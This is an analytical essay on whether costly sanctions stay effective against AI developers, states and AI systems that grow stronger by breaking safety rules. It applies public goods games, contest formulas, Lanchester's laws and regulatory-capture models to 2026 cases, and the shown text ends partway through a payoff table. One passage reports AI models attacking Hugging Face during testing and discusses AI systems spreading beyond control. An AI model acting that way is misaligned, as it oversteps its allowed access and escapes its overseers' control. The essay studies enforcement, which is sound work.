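# When rule-breaking AI actors outgrow the enforcers who sanction them

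## The problem, and how sanctions work between equals

Costly punishment is a penalty that hurts the punisher as well as the target, such as a trade embargo, a boycott or a long lawsuit. Game theorists use it to explain how groups keep to rules that each member would gain by breaking. They usually assume that a rule-breaker is no stronger than whoever punishes it. That assumption may fail in AI development, because a company or state that drops safety rules can save time and money, and so become harder to punish. The question is how long sanctions can keep working once that happens.

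A constrained actor is a developer, a state or an AI system that keeps to agreed safety rules and accepts the disadvantages of doing so. A violator drops the rules to gain speed, capability or money. An enforcer is anyone who imposes a sanction, and might be a rival developer, a regulator, a state or a coalition.

The allegations in two lawsuits over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, fit much of the pattern. The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon are suing several of Musk's companies over Grok's ability to make sexualised images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). Virginia alleges that the companies stripped out standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users, according to Outlook India's *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'*. The complaints also allege that the team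 testing Grok's safeguards shrank to two or three people, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States Over Grok AI*. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, cites a zero-tolerance policy on child exploitation and says it has strengthened Grok's protections.

The two states filed suit on 23 November 2026, about eleven months after Grok's image tools opened to all users in December 2025. In between, Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, and the company limited image generation to paying users, which in Virginia's view only made the abuse profitable. Virginia now wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and any profits the companies made from the violations.

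The Grok case does not establish that the gains made the companies harder to punish. Musk put more than $445 million into the 2026 US elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, but he was very rich before Grok existed, and two states sued anyway. Other AI money was aimed more directly at the people who write the rules. Leading the Future, a funding network that favours light regulation, spent $8 million trying to defeat Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, in a congressional primary in June. A rival network, Public First, which Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei helps to fund, spent $15 million supporting Bores, who lost. In November, though, ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed won, including the architects of California's and Colorado's AI laws. Developers can spend money for or against the people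 who would punish them, but it doesn't reliably get the result they want. The money in these races was also not the proceeds of any proven violation.

### A closing window

Some developers now describe the problem in similar terms. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for binding safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Lehane (2026) wrote that policymakers face "a closing window to establish durable safeguards" before AI capabilities outpace the institutions that govern them, but he didn't estimate when the window would close.

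OpenAI has an obvious interest here because the federal rules would bind it, though that doesn't make Lehane's claim false. It wants the rules to bind only a handful of well-resourced laboratories. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that critics close to the White House accuse the big companies of lobbying for rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. The exemption for small developers weakens that charge but doesn't refute it, since a challenger would become subject to the rules just as it caught up. OpenAI had also lobbied against some of the California bills that Lehane endorsed in the same statement. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler point out in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a funder of Leading the Future.

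There are also two kinds of window. One depends on the legislative calendar and can reopen after it closes. A week after Lehane's statement, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Congress had essentially run out of time to act before the midterm elections. That window may already be reopening, since the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee chairs promising investigations of AI companies. Lehane's window depends on relative strength, which is the violator's strength divided by the enforcer's. If that ratio keeps rising, a sanction that would have worked last year may not work next year, whoever wins the election. The sanction window is the period in which sanctions can still restore or protect compliance.

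### Who punishes whom

Lehane asks for industry standards, national law and international standards. Each implies a different pairing of enforcer and violator.

When developers sanction another developer, the two sides are close in strength and compete with each other. Laboratories could exclude a violator from joint work, refuse it access to their models, or publicise what it did, but doing so would leave them less time and money for their own models. Lehane proposes that frontier laboratories start building voluntary standards immediately, with or without the government, but he names no penalty for a laboratory that ignores them.

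A regulator has legal authority over a company and does not compete with it, but it still faces difficulties, starting with proving a violation. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. To punish that release, a regulator would first have to show that its reading of the framework, which OpenAI wrote, was correct.

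Another difficulty is that a fixed fine matters less to a company the more it earns. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill still in committee in late November 2026, would let the US Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The effect of a shutdown order, unlike that of a fine, does not shrink in the same way as a company's earnings grow.

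Regulators can also sometimes act quickly, before a developer has time to outgrow the state. Anthropic launched its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to the company's account, as relayed by the law firm Faegre Drinker, the US government restricted them three days later, citing national security.

A coalition facing a state has no court to appeal to, so it has to rely on measures such as trade restrictions. US controls on selling advanced AI chips to China are the closest working example, although Washington uses them to limit China's capabilities rather than to punish a breach of an agreed safety rule. Such restrictions also cost the enforcer's own companies money, and those companies resist them. Lau and colleagues recount that after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its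 H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

Companies can also get around controls through third countries, which is why a coalition matters. In November the department moved against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. It also put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, and six other Southeast Asian firms on its Entity List, a trade blacklist.

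The pairings can overlap. The European Commission is investigating the Grok affair under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which formally sets a regulator against a company. But Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that the US administration is putting intense pressure on European regulators to scale back enforcement of that law. An enforcer in that position has to consider the strength of both the company and the government behind it.

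AI systems that act outside human control are a further kind of violator. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, a repository for open-source AI tools, in a campaign that KQED describes as thousands of automated actions within hours. A model cannot be fined, and the available sanctions are to restrict it, retrain it or switch it off. A developer who does so loses the use of the model, so the punishment burdens the system's owner. The Kill Switch Act, a bill that came two days after OpenAI's disclosure, covers only incidents outside structured testing, in systems that an operator offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill as drafted might well not cover it.

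### The equal-strength model

A model in which strength plays no part is a useful starting point for seeing what would change as a violator grows stronger. *Punishment in bipartite societies* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses one as its baseline: the public goods game, the standard model of shared effort that everyone is tempted to leave to others. Each of N players either pays one unit into a common pool or pays nothing. The game multiplies the pool by r and splits the result equally among all N players, including those who paid nothing. If r is smaller than N, a player who pays in one unit gets back only r/N of it. So each player does better by paying nothing, even though (for r above 1) all of them would do better if everyone paid.

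Feng and colleagues do not discuss AI, so applying their work to AI developers is an interpretation. In this reading, the contribution is safety work, and the pool is the benefits all developers share when the others are careful, such as fewer accidents and more public trust. Safety work takes effort and can delay other work. OpenAI said that tightening security for training and evaluating its models had taken "substantial engineering work", Fortune (2026) reported in August, and the company paused some internal work on its model Astra until stronger controls were in place.

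Now add punishment. Every contributor punishes every non-contributor in its group. Each act of punishment costs the punisher λ (the punishment cost) and takes γ from the target (the sanction force). A player who complies earns π_C and a player who violates earns π_D:

$$\pi_C = \frac{r(n_C+1)}{N} - 1 - \lambda n_D \qquad\qquad \pi_D = \frac{r\,n_C}{N} - \gamma n_C$$

Here n_C and n_D are the numbers of compliers and violators among the other N − 1 members of the group.

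With five developers, r = 4, λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.8, a developer that complies while the other four break the rules ends up with −0.6. It gets back 0.8 of the unit it contributes and loses 0.4 by punishing the violators. It would earn 0 by joining them. If just one of the other four complies, the incentive reverses. Complying then earns 0.3, while violating still earns 0 because the fine of 0.8 cancels the violator's share of the pool.

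The next step is from one group to a whole population, of which a share x complies and from which groups form at random. On average, complying then beats violating by

$$\Delta(x) = \left(\frac{r}{N} - 1\right) - \lambda(N-1)(1-x) + \gamma(N-1)x$$

The first term is the net loss on one's own contribution. The second is the expense of punishing the violators one meets, and the third is the fines one avoids by not being a violator.

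Replicator dynamics turns this difference into movement. It is a rule under which a strategy that earns more than the average gains followers, and gains them faster the more it earns. In biology the mechanism is reproduction. Among companies it would be imitation (a laboratory sees that a careless rival is doing better and relaxes its own rules) or attrition, as the laboratories that earn less drop out. The equation is

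$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\,\Delta(x)$$

The factor x(1 − x) slows the change when nearly everyone is already doing the same thing. The direction depends only on the sign of Δ(x), and setting Δ(x) to zero gives the compliance threshold:

$$x^* = \frac{(N-1)\lambda + 1 - r/N}{(N-1)(\gamma+\lambda)}$$

With the numbers above, the numerator is 4 × 0.1 + 1 − 0.8 = 0.6 and the denominator is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, so x* = 1/6.

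This x* is an unstable balance point. Δ(x) rises with x because each extra complier adds another punisher and removes a target that the others would have to reduce their own payoffs to punish. (The slope is (N − 1)(γ + λ). Feng and colleagues give it as γ(N − 1), omitting λ, but the sign and their conclusion are the same.) Slightly above x*, complying gives the higher payoff, so more actors comply, which increases the advantage of complying until everyone does it. Slightly below x*, the same feedback runs in reverse and compliance dies out.

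| Share complying (x) | Advantage of complying, Δ(x) | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.6 | everyone already violates, and stays there |
| 0.10 | −0.24 | compliance falls |
| 1/6 | 0 | balance, until something disturbs it |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | compliance rises |
| 0.50 | 1.2 | compliance rises |
| 1 | 3.0 | everyone already complies, and stays there |

Without punishment, Δ would be −0.2 at every level of compliance, and compliance would disappear from any starting point. Punishment makes full compliance self-sustaining, but compliance still disappears in a population that starts below the threshold x*. The threshold rises when sanctioning burdens the enforcer more or hurts the violator less. Doubling λ to 0.2 raises x* from 1/6 to 1/4, and halving γ to 0.4 raises it from 1/6 to 0.3.

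The replicator equation describes a very large population of actors who copy successful strategies and never look ahead, but there are only a few frontier laboratories, and they plan. For them, x* is better read as the level of compliance a sanction regime needs before it can sustain itself than as a forecast of what five companies will do.

### Two assumptions

The formula assumes that every rule-keeper also punishes violators. But a developer can keep the rules and leave the punishing to others, which is called second-order free-riding. It gets the same share of the pool as its neighbours and avoids losing λ for each violator it ignores. In the five-developer example, with three violators, a rule-keeper that doesn't punish finishes 0.3 ahead of one that does. Something similar could happen among American states, since users everywhere would benefit from a safer Grok while Virginia and Oregon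 pay for their own lawsuits.

Punishment can also decline because it works. *Darwinian Evolution of Cooperation via Punishment in the "Public Goods" Game* (Hintze and Adami, 2010) simulated 1,024 players in groups of five, each with an inherited probability of contributing and another of punishing. Where punishment was effective and reduced the punisher's own payoff only slightly, violators almost disappeared. Punishers then had almost nobody to punish, so selection no longer favoured punishing and its probability drifted at random. In these runs the average probability of punishing never exceeded one half, even where nearly everyone contributed. If it drifts low enough, violators can return suddenly.

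Hintze and Adami also give an approximate condition under which players do better by contributing, ignoring mutation and what punishers lose by punishing. For groups of five it is r > 5(1 − βp), where p is the share of players who punish and β is the strength of punishment on their scale. With r = 4 and β = 0.8, more than a quarter of the players must punish. Counting the developers who follow the rules would not show whether the condition holds, because it depends on how many of them punish.

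The formula also assumes that λ and γ are the same for every enforcer and every target at all times. Feng and colleagues relax part of this assumption in the main part of their paper, where the population has two groups and compliers punish only violators from the other group. When both groups had equal powers (λ = 0.2 and γ = 0.4), compliance survived in their example. They then let members of one group lose less when they punished and when they were punished. In the most unequal version, where λ fell to 0.05 for that group's punishers and γ fell to 0.2 for its violators, its members stopped complying, and compliance in the weaker group collapsed too. Unequal strength can therefore wreck a sanction regime that works between equals. But in their model the stronger group has its advantage from the start, and breaking the rules does not add to it.

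## Making the cost and force of a sanction depend on relative strength

Suppose some developers drop their safety rules, save time by doing so, and each end up four times as strong as any developer that might punish them. In the equal-strength model, punishing one of them still costs an enforcer 0.1 and takes 0.8 from the target, so the compliance threshold x* stays at 1/6. That can't be right, but there are several ways to correct it. A stronger violator might win more of its disputes, hurt its enforcers more, pay to avoid punishment, or become a supplier that the enforcers can't do without. Economists and biologists have formulas for most of these effects, nearly all devised for subjects other than AI. The formulas differ in how fast sanctions weaken as the relative strength, ρ, rises.

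### Sanctions as contests

One approach treats a sanction as a contest that the enforcer can lose. The economist Gordon Tullock devised the usual formula while studying rent-seeking, which means spending resources to win favours rather than to produce anything. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applies it to a much wider range of conflicts, including wars, lawsuits and election campaigns:

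$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \left(\frac{C_1}{C_2}\right)^m$$

C₁ and C₂ are the resources that the two sides commit, and p₁ and p₂ are their chances of winning (or their shares, if they can divide the prize). The exponent m sets how much it helps to be bigger. Since the two chances add up to 1, an enforcer facing a violator that commits ρ times as much wins with probability

$$p_E = \frac{1}{1+\rho^m}$$

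Two equally strong sides each win half the time. If ρ = 4, the enforcer's chance of winning is 1/5 (0.20) when m = 1 and 1/17 (about 0.06) when m = 2.

If γ = 0.8 in the five-developer example is the average loss when half of all sanctions succeed, a successful sanction takes 1.6 from the violator. Against violators four times as strong as the enforcer, γ falls to 0.32 with m = 1 and 0.09 with m = 2, which raises the compliance threshold from 1/6 to 0.36 and 0.77, respectively. The enforcer loses λ whether or not a sanction succeeds, so its average loss per successful sanction rises from 2λ to 5λ with m = 1 and 17λ with m = 2.

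Everything here depends on m, and theory doesn't supply its value. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya sort the theoretical justifications for contest formulas into four types, and the family that contains Tullock's ratio can be derived under each type. This supports the formula's general shape, but an analyst still has to estimate m from the outcomes of real disputes.

The formula compares what each side commits to the contest, which may differ from what it owns. The US government has far more money than any AI company, but a state attorney general with a few lawyers on a case may face a larger team on the other side. A regulator can lower ρ in a week by assigning more staff, and a company can raise it again by hiring another law firm. If m is 2, an enforcer that is far behind gets increasing returns from extra effort. Doubling its commitment against a violator that started four times as strong raises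 its chance of success from 0.06 to 0.20. Hirshleifer shows that these increasing returns last until the weaker side commits about 58% as much as the stronger one. They don't occur if m is 1 or less.

Hirshleifer's complaint about the ratio formula is that in it nobody ever gives up. If one side commits nothing, the other wins everything with the smallest effort, so each side always has a reason to commit something. In practice enforcers often stay out of fights altogether. He therefore proposes a second formula, which depends on the difference between the two commitments:

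$$p_E = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,k(C_V-C_E)}}$$

C_V is the violator's commitment, C_E is the enforcer's, and k has the same role that m had before. With k = 0.02, an enforcer that commits 10 against a violator's 40 wins with probability 0.35. If both commitments grow tenfold, to 100 and 400, their ratio stays the same but the enforcer's chance of winning drops to about 1 in 400. If sanctions on AI developers work like this, growth on both sides can make an enforcer less likely to win, even when the violator grows no faster than the enforcer.

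The difference formula can also explain why an enforcer might not try to sanction a violator. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the first player values the prize at 400 and the second at 100, with k = 0.04. The first commits about 66, and the second does best by committing nothing and accepting a 6.7% share. A regulator that values a case a quarter as much as the company does might make the same choice, and its inaction would look like approval to an outsider.

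Hirshleifer expects the ratio formula to fit when conditions are close to ideal, with an open battlefield, full information, and weapons that don't lose their effect. He expects the difference formula to fit better when there are places to hide, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. He says the same goes for lawsuits and political campaigns. By that reasoning, the ratio would suit a regulator and a company arguing over a known release before one judge, while the difference formula would suit a coalition trying to sanction a state that conceals its data centres, or a developer hunting for copies of an AI system that has spread beyond its control.

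### Many enforcers against one strong violator

Contest formulas put all the enforcers on one side of a fraction and ignore how they fight. In 1916 Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, modeled the fighting itself with equations for losses in battle. *Fight the power* (Johnson and MacKay 2015) applies these equations to human evolution. Hirshleifer treats Lanchester's battles as the extreme case of the ratio formula, in which m is infinite and the stronger side always wins. Lanchester's equations add a way to work out which side is stronger when one has more fighters and the other has better ones.

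In the simpler case, soldiers fight one-on-one along a line. The same number on each side are fighting at any moment, so a side's extra members wait their turn. A side's losses depend on the quality of its opponents, not their number. A side's strength is the quality of its members times their number, which is Lanchester's linear law.

When every member of each side can attack any member of the other, a side with twice as many members inflicts losses twice as fast and spreads the enemy's attacks over twice as many targets. Because numbers help in both ways, the square law defines a side's strength as the quality of its members times the square of their number.

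If one violator is ρ times as strong as each enforcer, matching it takes ρ enforcers under the linear law but only √ρ under the square law. Ten enforcers can therefore match a violator ten times as strong as each of them under the linear law, and one a hundred times as strong under the square law.

The same equations give a punishment cost. If n enforcers fight until they have beaten a single violator, the average share of its own strength that each one loses is

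$$\lambda_{\text{linear}} = \frac{\rho}{n} \qquad\qquad \lambda_{\text{square}} = 1-\sqrt{1-\frac{\rho}{n^2}} \approx \frac{\rho}{2n^2}$$

For ten enforcers and ρ = 4, that is 40% under the linear law and 2% under the square law. This only makes sense if a violator can lose strength gradually, which Johnson and MacKay allow for when they suggest counting blows or injuries instead of deaths. In their example, with equally skilled fighters and one side outnumbering the other three to one, a member of the larger side has a 1 in 3 chance of dying under the linear law and a 1 in 18 chance under the square law.

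Under the square law, an enforcer also does better by fighting violators separately. If a hundred fighters meet a hundred equally strong opponents all at once, both sides are wiped out. If they meet fifty first and then the other fifty, they win with 71 survivors. Under the linear law, splitting the enemy makes no difference.

All of this depends on whether the enforcers can act against the same target at once. In 1867 about a thousand Sioux warriors attacked some 26 American soldiers and a few armed civilians behind a ring of wagons in Wyoming. For part of the fight the attackers came up a narrow ravine, where only their front rank could shoot, and the defenders held out. A company is similarly protected if only one regulator has jurisdiction over it, because the other regulators can't join in, however many there are. If ten countries could each shut the company out of their markets on the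 same day, conditions would be closer to those of the square law.

Johnson and MacKay call the evidence for the square law in real battles "scant". Land and air battles are usually closer to the linear law, because the weaker side finds ways to stop the stronger one from fighting with all its members at once. A company with good lawyers would presumably do the same. The linear law is therefore the safer default, and anyone using the square law should first be able to name the enforcers and explain how they would act together.

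Human punishment may be a case where the square law did apply. Paul Bingham's coalitional enforcement hypothesis, from *Human uniqueness* (1999), starts with accurate throwing. Once several people could injure a cheat from a distance, each ran very little risk. Okada and Bingham model this idea as a game in *Human uniqueness-self-interest and social cooperation* (2008). They find that large-scale cooperation among animals with conflicting interests, whether or not they are relatives, can last only if the animals can threaten one another with very little loss to themselves. Coercing a cheat can then benefit the coercer immediately, so nobody has to be public-spirited.

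Weapons may not even be necessary. According to *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, a group that can pick a victim and make a plan can kill an intimidating fighter at exceptionally low risk to itself. On this account, subordinate males first used this ability to get rid of dominant ones, and their coalition then gained power over everyone else. A handful of developers or states that offer to police the rest could gain similar power.

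These hypotheses concern the distant past, and Johnson and MacKay point out that fighters then were similar in ability, whereas modern weapons can make one side's fighters better by orders of magnitude. Nobody was ever a hundred times as strong as his neighbour, but an AI developer or an AI system might be, and under the linear law ten neighbours would then be far too few.

### Cheaper punishment, and retaliation

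*Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) applies a related idea to a model of cooperation. Punishers in the model first signal that they are willing to punish a violator, and go ahead only if enough others signal too. The total cost of punishing a violator also falls as more punishers take part. Under these conditions, punishment can spread even when punishers start out rare, because none of them has to fight a violator alone.

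A simple formula with this property charges each of n punishers

$$\lambda(n) = \frac{\lambda_1}{n^a}$$

where λ₁ is what a lone punisher would pay. The total is λ₁/nᵃ⁻¹, which falls as n grows only if a is greater than 1. With a = 2, four punishers pay 1/16 of λ₁ each and a quarter of it between them. With a = 1 they share a fixed bill. Lanchester's laws supply a reason for each value. Under the linear law the enforcers' total loss is ρ however many of them there are (so a = 1), and under the square law it is roughly ρ/2n (so a = 2). A coalition of developers who agree to cut off a violator's access to their models might get something close to a = 2 if the violator can't punish any one of them for joining. If they only split the fees for a lawsuit, it is a = 1.

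A second, similar-looking effect is easy to count twice. Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012), in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations*, note that the total cost of punishing falls as punishers become common because fewer violators are left to punish. Each act of punishment still costs the same. The equal-strength model already includes this effect through the term that multiplies λ by the share of violators.

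Powers and colleagues mainly study violators who punish back. With their parameter values and a large group, compliers who punish will spread once they make up more than a third of the population, provided the violators don't retaliate. With the same payoffs, that threshold rises to 0.58 if violators punish the compliers with equal force, and to 0.81 if they punish four times as hard, as stronger violators might. The analyst can add this retaliation directly to λ. It matters most between rival developers, who can sue one another, poach staff or withdraw services that the other side needs.

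### Buying a way out

A company facing a regulator rarely needs to win a fight. It only has to make enforcement more trouble than it is worth to the official in charge. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, build a model around this. The enforcer gets some benefit B from enforcing the law, perhaps a better career or a clear conscience. By spending K(A), the firm can inflict harm A on the enforcer through delay, intimidation, character assassination or donations to political opponents. Once A reaches B the enforcer gives up. Escape therefore has a price, X = K(B), and a firm facing a fine F pays whichever is smaller:

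$$\text{payment} = \min(F, X)$$

Raising the fine above X only increases subversion. Glaeser and Shleifer make this objection to the old economic argument for very large penalties that are rarely imposed. Such penalties save the state money on investigations but give violators a strong reason to corrupt the process.

To turn the payment into γ, divide it by the size of the firm, because the equal-strength model measures everything against the firm's own safety contribution and a bigger firm has a bigger one to make. If the enforcer stays the same size while the firm grows,

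$$\gamma(\rho) = \min\left(f, \frac{X}{\rho}\right)$$

where f is a fine that rises in step with the firm. Let f be 0.8 and X be 1.6. The ceiling starts to bind at ρ = 2, and by ρ = 4 the sanction force is down to 0.4, which raises the compliance threshold from 1/6 to 0.3. Doubling f changes neither number. Legislators can stop a flat fine from shrinking in relative terms by tying it to turnover, but that does nothing about X.

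Glaeser and Shleifer's point about courts and regulators follows from the size of the fines each needs. Suppose proper precautions cost a firm 10. A regulator who inspects, and catches missing precautions 80% of the time, must threaten a fine of at least 12.5. If a careless firm has a 20% chance of an accident, a court that punishes only careless firms, and only after an accident, must threaten at least 50. If precautions halve that chance, a court that makes firms pay for every accident, whether or not they were careless, must threaten at least 100.

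| Size of firm | Fine a regulator needs | Fine a negligence court needs | Fine a strict-liability court needs | What works if escape costs 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.5 | 50 | 100 | regulator, negligence |
| 2 | 25 | 100 | 200 | regulator only |
| 5 | 62.5 | 250 | 500 | nothing |

Small, frequent fines for missing precautions remain effective longest as the firm grows. However, the 2001 paper describes X as money the firm spends before it knows whether it will have an accident, while the paper's thresholds work only if the firm pays X when a penalty threatens. A firm that had to pay in advance would compare X with the price of precautions, and regulation would lose its advantage over negligence suits. Companies pay legal fees when a penalty threatens, but they pay for election spending, such as the AI industry's in 2026, in advance. The case for regulators over courts is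 therefore stronger against companies that litigate than against those that spend on elections.

The paper's historical example is the United States after the Civil War. A large though incomplete survey in 1832 had found 106 manufacturing firms with assets above $100,000. By 1917, 278 firms had more than $20 million. In Glaeser and Shleifer's account, the harm firms could do grew with their size over that period while the price of subverting a court did not, and courts that had coped with small defendants could not cope with large ones. According to a journalist's account from 1894, Standard Oil bribed and intimidated witnesses, pressured judges and legislators, and destroyed evidence. Many firms simply had better lawyers and could wait longer. Families of workers killed in industrial accidents got eight months' pay on average, and about 40% got nothing.

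The state eventually recovered. Congress created a railroad regulator in 1887 and by 1906 had given it the power to set rates. Reformers also let voters remove judges, protected civil servants from party machines, and broke up some of the largest firms. In the model, these measures increase B, make K(A) steeper, or reduce the size of the firm. So an enforcer may be able to restore a sanction regime that a violator has outgrown by changing X. But the reforms came years, possibly decades, after the growth that made them necessary, and an enforcer of AI rules might not have decades to respond.

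This history is more an illustration of the model than a test of it. Much of the evidence comes from campaigning journalists, and nobody measured X. Legal doctrines that favoured employers might also have produced some of the outcomes without any subversion. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* objects that firms can subvert regulators as well as courts, so neither is better in general. Glaeser and Shleifer largely accept that regulators became vulnerable later in the twentieth century, and in the abstract of their 2003 version they say only that private litigation "may be" more vulnerable. The ceiling holds either way, because it applies to any enforcer that a firm can wear down.

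An exception that could matter for AI arises when two firms of similar strength fight each other through the same court. Each can outbid the other, so X rises with their size. Glaeser and Shleifer's example is the battle between Cornelius Vanderbilt and Jay Gould for the Erie railroad, in which both sides acquired judges and the New York legislature ended up holding something like an auction. Similarly, neither of two equally large AI developers could escape a sanction cheaply in a dispute with the other, though either could in a dispute with members of the public.

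### Punishing a firm the enforcer depends on

Even an incorruptible enforcer with a certain win might hold back, because it needs what the violator supplies. Suppose a fraction d of every loss it inflicts comes back to it, through lost services, jobs or tax revenue. Then

$$\lambda = \lambda_0 + d\gamma$$

where λ₀ is the ordinary expense of punishing. With λ₀ = 0.1, γ = 0.8 and d = 0.25, the punishment cost triples to 0.3, and the compliance threshold in the five-developer example rises from 1/6 to 0.32. A harsher sanction helps only up to a point. As γ grows, the threshold falls towards d/(1 + d), which is 0.2 here, and it can't go any lower. If enforcers lose as much as the violator does, no sanction can rescue a population in which fewer than half comply.

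Strength enters the formula through d. When a firm doubles its share of an economy, or of a government's computing, punishing it will usually do twice as much harm to everyone else. The formula suits a state that runs its own services on a developer's models, or a coalition whose companies sell to the country it wants to sanction, as American chipmakers do to China. It also covers a developer that has to switch off its own AI system. In that case, d could be close to 1 if the developer relies on the system for most of its work.

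When the offender is a large bank, this problem is popularly called "too big to jail". In December 2012 the US Justice Department let HSBC pay about $1.9 billion and deferred its prosecution, although the bank had admitted failing to stop drug cartels from laundering money through it. The following March the attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some institutions had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges might hurt the economy.

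Later events fit the formula less well. Holder soon insisted that no bank was too big to jail. In 2014 Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas both pleaded guilty to crimes, with BNP Paribas paying almost $9 billion, and in 2015 Citicorp and JPMorgan Chase pleaded guilty over the rigging of currency markets. None of these convictions brought down a bank or set off a crisis. Perhaps prosecutors had overestimated d. But American regulators had also let Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas keep their licences, which removed the most dangerous consequence of a conviction. In that case the authorities reduced d by choosing a weaker sanction that left the bank running. Either way, an enforcer's belief that punishing somebody would do too much harm is weak evidence of how much harm it would do, especially since the violator has every reason to encourage that belief.

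### When two groups have unequal powers

Feng and colleagues come closest to building unequal strength into the public goods game itself. They conclude that unequal punishment eliminates the fully compliant state, based on the collapse in their two-group game, where players punish only members of the other group. But their equations suggest a narrower conclusion.

The example has groups of five players, r = 3, and a population with 40% in the stronger group and 60% in the weaker one. At the start, three-quarters of the stronger group and two-thirds of the weaker group comply. When both groups have equal powers, a member of the stronger group does better by complying, with an advantage of 0.08. In the most unequal version, that advantage becomes −0.12, so the stronger group's compliance starts to fall. Members of the weaker group initially do equally well by complying or violating. As fewer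 members of the stronger group comply, violators in the weaker group face fewer punishers, and the weaker group's compliance falls too.

Those runs changed two things at once. Punishers in the stronger group gave up less to punish, which by itself would have raised the advantage of complying from 0.08 to 0.20. Violators in that group also received smaller fines, and only this change reduced the advantage. The result therefore shows that weak sanctions on the strong are harmful, but not that all inequality is.

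Full compliance can also persist, because if everyone complies at the start, a member of the stronger group still loses a little by breaking the rules (0.08 again). But members of the stronger group now gain from complying only if at least 87% of the weaker group complies, up from 61% when the groups had equal power. A regime that starts near full compliance could therefore survive the inequality, though the one in the example started with too little compliance.

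The relative size of the groups also matters, because the strong don't punish their own. With the moderately unequal powers that Feng and colleagues use elsewhere, full compliance can hold when r is above 2.6 if the stronger group is 30% of the population, but r has to be above 3.4 if that group is 60%, because fewer outsiders are left to punish the strong. These percentages are fixed during a run, so the model can compare a world with strong violators to one without them, but it can't show one turning into the other.

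### Choosing a formula

The choice should start from how a violator would actually escape, and each formula comes with an observation that would count against it.

| Formula | Pairing it suits | Sign that it is the wrong choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio contest | regulator against company, in an open dispute | success rates change when both sides scale up together |
| Difference contest | coalition against a secretive state, or developer against a hidden AI system | success rates stay the same when both sides scale up together |
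| Linear law | enforcers who have to act one at a time | each new enforcer reduces the total cost of punishing |
| Square law | many developers or countries that can cut off a violator at once | new enforcers only split the same total cost |
| Subversion ceiling | regulator or court against a company that lobbies and litigates | higher fines still change what the largest firms do |
| Dependence | government against its supplier, or developer against its own AI system | enforcers who do punish lose much less than they feared |

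Setting m too low, or using the square law for enforcers who can't really act together, makes sanctions look stronger than they are and the sanction window look longer. Assuming a subversion ceiling that doesn't exist, or exaggerating dependence, has the opposite effect. An enforcer that underestimates sanctions in this way may give up on a penalty that would have worked, and it won't discover the mistake because it never imposes the penalty. Overestimates tend to show up once someone imposes a sanction.

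The formulas can also be combined. A company might have a good chance of winning in court and also be able to end the case for a price. The enforcer's chance of winning is then multiplied by the smaller of the fine and X.

The differences are large enough to reverse a decision. In the five-developer example, with half of the population complying and every violator four times as strong as an enforcer, compliance recovers under the subversion ceiling (threshold 0.30) and under a ratio contest with m = 1 (threshold 0.36). It dies out under a ratio contest with m = 2, where the threshold is 0.77.

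## Sanctions in a model of an AI development race

A developer that skips safety work mostly gains time, which the public goods game does not represent. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) instead model AI development as a race in *To regulate or not*. In a follow-up, they let developers punish one another, and their equations can be used to check how well a sanction works against increasingly fast violators.

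### The race

Two developers race to complete W steps and win a prize B, which stands for dominance of some field through AI. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions, which costs it c and moves it forward 1 step, or ignores them, which costs nothing and moves it forward s steps, where s is greater than 1. The first to finish takes the prize, and they split it if they finish together. In every round they also share a small income b from their products, in proportion to their speeds. A developer that ignores safety risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of this disaster is p_r if the developer ignored safety in every round, and proportionally less if it did so in only some.

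Han and colleagues usually set W = 100, B = 10,000, b = 4 and c = 1, and they judge developers by average payoff per round. An unsafe developer with s = 1.5 beats a safe one and collects the prize after 67 rounds instead of 100, which counts as 150 a round. Leaving out b and c, which shift the figures by only a few units, the payoffs per round are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
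| Safe developer | 50 | 0 |
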